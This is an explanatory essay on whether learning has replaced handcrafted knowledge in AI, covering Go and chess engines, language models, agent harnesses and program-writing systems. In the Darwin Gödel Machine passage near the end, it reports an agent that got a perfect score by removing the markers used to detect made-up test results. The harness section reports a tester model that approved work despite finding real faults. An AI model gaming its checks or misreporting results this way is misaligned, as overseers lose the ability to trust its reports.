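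Threats and pawn structure are ideas from human chess, so people are again choosing which features the program uses, although training now sets how much each input matters. The search is still alpha-beta, with many hand-written heuristics. The volunteers test proposed changes in thousands of games and keep those that help, so trial and error has shaped even the hand-written parts.

Stockfish's developers report that it consistently wins engine championships. Its success complicates Sutton's reading of chess. Learned evaluation has clearly beaten handwritten evaluation, but Stockfish, which combines learned evaluation with a specialised, hand-designed search, has stayed ahead of programs closer to AlphaZero's general design.

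### KataGo's shortcuts

Designed knowledge also returned to Go, where it greatly reduced the computation needed for training. David Wu's KataGo learns from self-play, as AlphaZero does. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports a fiftyfold reduction in computation compared with similar methods. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had needed thousands of them for two weeks.

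Much of the saving came from general improvements that could help in other fields, and the rest from techniques specific to Go. For example, KataGo's network learns to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game. A win or loss provides one piece of information, while ownership provides 361, one for each point on the board, which help the network learn which part of the board it misjudged. Turing had expected learning from rewards alone to be slow for much the same reason. Wu also gave the network some hand-made inputs about captures.

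According to Sutton, such additions should help at first and then hold a program back. KataGo's first published version took 513 processor-days to train, and later versions took more than 15,000. After this roughly thirtyfold increase, KataGo was still the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, so any plateau had yet to appear. DeepMind never released AlphaZero for comparison.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

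In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses every stone in it. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. More search did not fully protect KataGo, which could still lose when it made ten million search steps before every move.

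People could learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. It also sometimes beat two other self-taught programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which suggests that the weakness was not specific to KataGo's design.

Wu responded by adding positions from such attacks to KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), several of the same researchers trained new attackers against the repaired versions. One still used rings and won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network. Wu then added positions from that attack too. Another attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network, even though KataGo now searched 16 times as much before each move. The repairs made the attack less reliable but did not remove the weakness, and human players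 find these positions easy to handle.

The researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and a new attacker beat the new network too, so convolution can't be the only cause. A more likely cause is that self-play seldom produces such rings, because neither side has learned to aim for them.

KataGo, like the speech recognisers, is brittle outside its training data. It is still far stronger than any person in ordinary games, and the attackers were trained to search for its weak points, a kind of test few hand-built programs have faced. But the result is evidence against any claim that learning from experience is enough to make a system robust.

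### Why games favour learning

Chess and Go have exact rules that a programmer can write out in full. These rules determine the best move in every position, so a program with enough computation needs no other information to find it. A medical program given only the rules of chemistry would still have to find out what is wrong with the patient.

A program can also simulate games quickly and safely. AlphaZero played its 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. By contrast, the robot Shakey could take hours to push a few blocks, and a medical program that learned by trying treatments on patients would do a great deal of harm.

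Every game of chess or Go ends with a clear result that no expert has to judge. A program can therefore generate its own training data by playing against itself, and the games stay useful because its opponent improves at the same rate. Written text provides no comparable measure of whether an answer is true or helpful.

Games are good evidence that learning can discover knowledge that people could not write down, but they are a poor guide to how easily it will do so in other domains. AlphaZero could not apply its chess training even to shogi, so DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game.

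## Language models: how much human knowledge remains

Unlike AlphaZero's networks, a single language model can do many kinds of task, such as translating, writing programs and discussing a medical case. Nobody wrote rules for these tasks, which seems to confirm that learning works better than handcrafting. People did write the text that the models learn from, however, and developers select it, set training tasks and build software around the finished model. Even the critics of handcrafting disagree about what this means for their argument.

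### The grammars and lexicons they replaced

In the 1970s and 1980s, a typical program for understanding English had a lexicon of words and their possible roles, a grammar listing the ways words combine, and a parser that used both to work out a sentence's structure. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two structures, because either person may have the telescope. In *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982), Kenneth Church and Ramesh Patil showed how quickly the number of structures grows. Adding "on the hill" raises it to 5, and two more phrases of the same kind raise it to 14 and then 42. Programmers had to write more knowledge into the program to help it choose among them.

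Statistical methods gradually took over this work, a change Sutton traces to the speech competition of the 1970s. Many of these methods still learned from sentences whose structure linguists had marked by hand. Language models need no separate lexicon, grammar or parser. Like Jelinek's trigrams, they learn to predict what comes next in ordinary text, but from thousands of preceding words instead of two. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training raises the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next.

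A network has to learn a good deal of grammar to do this well. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick studied a related network that had learned to fill in missing words. They found information about parts of speech in its early layers and about who did what to whom in later ones, much the same order as the steps of the old hand-built programs.

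### Sutton's doubt

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton said that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another case in which adding human knowledge helped at first but other methods later did better.

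Sutton uses "experience" to mean acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A language model instead learns what a person wrote in a given situation, and its parameters stay the same when a conversation goes in an unexpected direction. Sutton also argued that the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn the habits of particular clients on the job. This argument is similar to Holland's about novelty, and it applies to both a fixed language model and a fixed set of rules.

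Patel suggested that human text could be a starting point. A model that has learned from people gets some answers right, and can then improve by trial and error. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers always get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. AlphaGo supports his view, because it began with human games and lost to a successor that used none. But that successor could play millions of games against itself, and exact rules determined who won. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, objects that throwing away what people and evolution have already learned would require an enormous amount of computation. So far Patel's suggestion has worked well, since the leading models learn first from text and then by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

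Sutton has since started a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the alternative. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Oak Lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses. Until it builds this agent, Sutton's claim that learning from experience will win remains a forecast. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his co-founder, also call training on machine-written text "a big mistake".

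### Is training text handcrafted?

A great deal of human work lies behind a language model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which is roughly 11 trillion words. If people wrote all of them at 1,000 words a day, the work took

11 × 10¹² ÷ (1,000 × 365) ≈ 30 million person-years

That is about 15,000 times the labour that went into Cyc, but people did nearly all of it for other reasons, before anyone thought of training a machine on it.

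The critics of expert systems objected more specifically to the knowledge engineer's task, which was to find out what an expert knew, state it as rules, foresee the exceptions and make the rules work together. People writing ordinary text, such as a complaint about a boiler on an internet forum, do none of this. They can also use grammar without being able to explain it, so their text records skills that they could not put into rules. In the soybean experiment, the experts' decisions proved more useful than the rules they stated, and ordinary text is a huge collection of people's decisions about what to say next.

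Text written for other purposes is therefore not handcrafted in the sense that mattered to Turing, Dreyfus or Holland, but it is still human knowledge, as Sutton says. Language models are strong evidence that nobody has to write the rules of a language or a trade into a machine. They do not show that a machine could have discovered on its own what people know. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a similar distinction in an interview that Willison quotes, saying that developers train these models through imitation of humans rather than through evolution.

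Text that people write for training is closer to knowledge engineering. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank a model's answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In their judgment, a small amount of purpose-made data improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size. However, the contractors supplied examples and preferences, and the model learned through training what these had in common.

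### Choosing data to suit the test

Anna Rogers (2026), who studies language processing at the IT University of Copenhagen, points out in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and leaves out the people who produce its training data. A chess program can generate its own games, but people have to write texts, and the quality of a text depends on why they wrote it. In her view, larger models have made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and have given researchers less control over that knowledge.

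She also objects to how developers select data. They try different mixtures of text and keep the one that scores best on chosen benchmarks. In her blog post for ICLR, a machine learning conference, she compares this with symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote hundreds of patterns. Developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. A large sample covers the common patterns, even those nobody has thought of. But most patterns in language are rare, and nobody knows which ones the sample has missed.

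*DataComp-LM* (2024), by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, shows how much the selection of training data matters. It compared ways of filtering web pages while keeping the training method the same. The best filter was a simple learned classifier that favoured pages resembling answers to instructions or popular explanations on Reddit. A model trained on the selected pages used 40 per cent less computing than the best earlier model with openly available data and beat it by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

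This supports Rogers on the importance of data, but her comparison with rule-writing goes too far. Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of a page's quality were of limited use in picking training data. The developers chose the benchmark and the candidate filters, then used measured results to decide which filter to use. A rule writer has to know the right answer, whereas they only had to recognise a better score. They could still end up with a model that does well on the benchmark and badly elsewhere.

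Rogers accepts that machine-written text can teach a model the form of a task, such as what a summary looks like, but argues that people must keep supplying facts and new ways of using language. That seems right for news or slang. It is less true of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers that no person has written.

### What people still design

Brooks argued more broadly in 2019 that it is "sleight of hand" to say AI succeeds without human help, because the human work has only moved elsewhere. One of his examples was a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but a camera records different colours in different light. Brooks argued that making a labelled training set large enough to teach a network to handle this would build in just as much knowledge as writing a module for colour. He wanted any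 comparison of methods to count everything each method uses, including human ingenuity and electric power.

The point about labels does not apply to most of a language model's training, in which the next word serves as the label. But people still design at least four things:

- the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections
- the selection of training data
- the tasks and rewards for learning by trial and error
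- the software around the finished model, which gives it tools and instructions

Brooks wrote that most problems needed a network designed for them. That is much less true now, since developers use transformers for text, images and speech. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a transformer's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered little compared with its size and the amounts of data and compute. Design in the wider sense still matters. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the compute needed falls 64-fold in four years. People now design fewer kinds of network, but the remaining design decisions affect almost all uses of AI.

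Rewards show a similar mixture. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned from text and trained it on mathematics and programming problems, without worked solutions to imitate. Simple hand-written rules rewarded correct final answers and reasoning set out in the required format. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so the developers gave the released version thousands of worked examples before this kind of training.

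In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the human-written problems as well. Their model made up programming puzzles and solved them, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. This resembles self-play in games, although people had chosen the three types of puzzle and the model had already learned from human text.

Such methods need fewer examples from people, but somebody has to define success, which is easy for a sum but hard for an essay or the running of an office. Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, observes that most organisations struggle to state their objectives clearly. Rogers cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that this kind of training takes more knowledge engineering than training a model to predict text.

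Some developers have gone back to writing rules, but in plain English. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced people's ratings of harmful answers with a model's ratings, based on a short list of written principles. The language model can apply a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" because it has already learned roughly what the words mean. MYCIN could not have used such a principle because it had no representation of harm.

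### Agent software that better models made unnecessary

An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Developers call the software around it a harness or scaffold, and writing one can be much like knowledge engineering. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a harness in which one copy of the model Claude planned an application, another wrote it and a third tested it. At first the tester often reported real faults but approved the work anyway. Several times, the engineer read its logs, found where its ratings differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions. For visual design, the engineer also wrote down rules of taste, such as marking down purple gradients over white cards.

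This harness cost over 20 times as much to run as a single copy of the model. But the video game it made was playable, while the single copy's game did not respond to the controls.

Parts of the harness soon became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so an earlier harness cleared the text from time to time and restarted the model with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the restarts had become "dead weight". The engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages with Opus 4.6.

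The planner and the tester were still useful. Without the planner, the model built a simpler product. When the harness produced a music program, the tester found that users could not drag clips along the timeline. Digital's engineers had kept adding rules to XCON, whereas this engineer could delete instructions whenever a better model arrived.

Larger comparisons give conflicting evidence on whether harnesses matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for fixing bugs in real software. Depending on the harness, scores ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The range may have narrowed partly because the later models already solved most of the problems that a good harness could help with.

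*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a simple harness and an elaborate one. On software repairs, the elaborate harness mainly helped the weaker models. On open-ended tasks such as writing a whole program, it helped the stronger models more, because the weaker ones could not reliably use the extra features. Adding five components to the simple harness raised the scores of two strong models by about 6 and 7 percentage points. Specialised tools and helpers gave the steadiest gains, while general-purpose helpers could make results worse.

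In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that the most capable models would depend less on their harness, but found that they did not. On the harder questions in a test for general assistants, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across three harnesses with runs affected by a software defect excluded, and by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6. The simplest harness had different web tools from the other two, and Starace had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may overstate how much harness design matters in normal use.

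More elaborate software is not always better, either. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, the research organisation METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple harnesses with those that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. The commercial products did no better for the two models it tested. Together, these results do not show a steady decline in how much design is useful. The engineer at Anthropic thought that the range of useful combinations moves, rather than shrinks, as models improve.

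*ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses that people had designed for the same model. The best solved 147 of 300 software problems, but the five together solved 184, which the paper treats as evidence that human designs leave much of a model's ability unused. Some of the difference is probably luck, since repeated runs of one harness would together solve a few more problems than a single run. Models can also write harnesses. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote them for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these, the small model outscored the full-sized GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four tests. A human-designed harness still did better where the researchers could not easily turn the reasoning into fixed steps.

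### From a geometry engine to ordinary language

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, divided the work between a trained language model and a symbolic engine. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C, the engine first applies rules of geometry until it runs out of new conclusions. If it has not reached the goal, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the engine can prove that the angles are equal.

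*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), by Trieu Trinh and colleagues, compares versions of this program on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

| Version | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics for adding points and lines | 18 |
| Engine with the language model | 25 |

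The engine was the same each time, so this is a good comparison of learned and hand-written heuristics. The learned ones helped it solve 11 more problems, and the hand-written ones 4 more. But the language model also depended on the engine for its training data, 100 million theorems with proofs that the engine had generated from random diagrams.

In July 2024 DeepMind tried an improved version of AlphaGeometry on that year's Olympiad problems, along with AlphaProof, which wrote formal proofs. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The two programs solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of six within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours, reading the original questions and writing its proofs in ordinary language. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. The best systems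 no longer needed the geometry engine that had been essential in 2024, which fits Sutton's pattern well.

### Proofs that a hand-built program checks

A proof in ordinary language has to convince a reader, and a long one may take experts months to check. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, automates the checking. The author writes each statement in Lean, and a small hand-written program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, regardless of how the author found it. To show that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, the author writes them as 2m and 2n, and Lean checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

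AlphaProof used this arrangement at the 2024 Olympiad. Its learned network proposed proof steps in Lean, and Lean checked them. DeepMind had trained the network by trial and error, improving it with each proof that Lean accepted. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of that year's problems, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved.

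Lean also has a library of definitions and theorems called mathlib. Volunteers had entered more than 200,000 theorems in it by 2025, mostly by hand. Like Cyc, it is a large store of formal knowledge, but it has been much easier to extend and reuse because mathematicians agree on exact definitions and Lean's kernel rejects any theorem without a valid proof. Cyc's staff had neither advantage when they wrote down everyday knowledge. In both systems, a person still has to check that a formal statement means what its author intended, because the software cannot.

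### Marcus's case for hybrids

Gary Marcus, who defended Lenat's choice of problem, has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Game over for pure LLMs* (2025), he welcomed Sutton's doubts about language models. They agreed that prediction alone is not enough and that machines need a model of the world. Sutton would rely more on learning from rewards, and Marcus more on hybrid systems and on constraints that designers build in from the start.

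Marcus argues for hybrids of neural networks and explicit programs in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). Neural networks learn well from examples but become unreliable on cases unlike their training data, whereas an explicit program applies the same rule to any input. A language model may make a mistake when it multiplies two 20-digit numbers without tools, but it can write one line of Python and get the exact product. Marcus counts a model that does this as a hybrid, along with AlphaGeometry. By this definition, hybrids are very common and include the systems in which language models write heuristics for planners.

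The main reply is that the learned part now does most of what handcrafted parts used to do. Sutton told Patel that general methods such as search and learning, which researchers used to call weak, "have just totally won". The Olympiad results of 2025 support this, since the models wrote their proofs without a symbolic engine. A Python interpreter also contains no knowledge of the task. A person who uses a calculator does not learn arithmetic from its maker, and few people would call the two together a hybrid intelligence.

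Marcus is right that explicit software makes learned systems more reliable, and the proofs checked in Lean are the best evidence for this. His preference for built-in constraints has less support, because language models in 2026 prove theorems and write large programs without hand-written concepts of objects, space or time. Such concepts might still make learning more efficient or reliable.

### Learned systems that write algorithms

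AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write the kind of explicit program that people used to write by hand. People supply a first version and a way of scoring the results. The system then repeats three steps:

1. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
2. A computer runs the new versions and scores them.
3. The system stores the good ones for the next round.

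Like AlphaEvolve, Lenat's AM changed short programs, but it depended on Lisp, in which small random changes often produced something meaningful. A language model has learned from a great deal of code which changes are likely to make sense. AlphaEvolve also meets one of Sutton's objections to models that only imitate. The Decoder reports his view that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. AlphaEvolve has all three, although people wrote the software that evaluates and retains programs.

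*AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, reports that the system of that name found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications, so applying it twice to 4 × 4 tables takes 49. AlphaEvolve, a learned system, also wrote a heuristic, a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google's engineers chose the formula over a neural network partly because they could read it, predict what it would do and correct it, which are the traditional advantages of symbolic AI.

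The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues, applies a similar method to an agent's own harness. The agent rewrites its code, and the system keeps useful versions as starting points for further changes. Its score on a set of software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent without any change to its language model's parameters. The system does a small part of what Clune proposed in 2019. It also had one of Eurisko's problems. When the researchers rewarded agents for not making up test results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up results.

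### AI that does AI research

Researchers have begun to measure how much of their own work these systems can do. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) studied transcripts of 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated time saving ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

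These figures cover only the tasks for which people chose to use the tool. Suppose it does half of someone's work five times as fast and does not affect the rest. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.6 of the original time, which makes the person about 1.7 times as fast overall. The staff may also have asked the agent to do things they would otherwise have skipped.

Faster programming also speeds up only part of research. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) adds the criticism that agents can reach results without reasoning as scientists do. It varies the model and the harness separately on a fixed set of tasks to measure how much each contributes.

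Learned systems that write programs make it harder to separate what is designed from what is learned. Google's scheduling formula is an explicit, readable rule, like one of XCON's, but no person wrote it. Whether a system stores its knowledge as explicit rules is therefore a separate question from whether people wrote them. The case against handwritten rules rests partly on the cost of skilled labour, which changes if a model can write and test the rules.

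Patel asked Sutton whether handcrafting might make sense again once the number of AI researchers grows with computing power. Sutton doubted that those researchers would need it, but said that the bitter lesson describes seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy. An agent could perhaps make the dozen or so daily rule changes that XCON needed in 1987 for much less than Digital paid its engineers, though Digital would still have had to tell the agent when it introduced a new disk drive.
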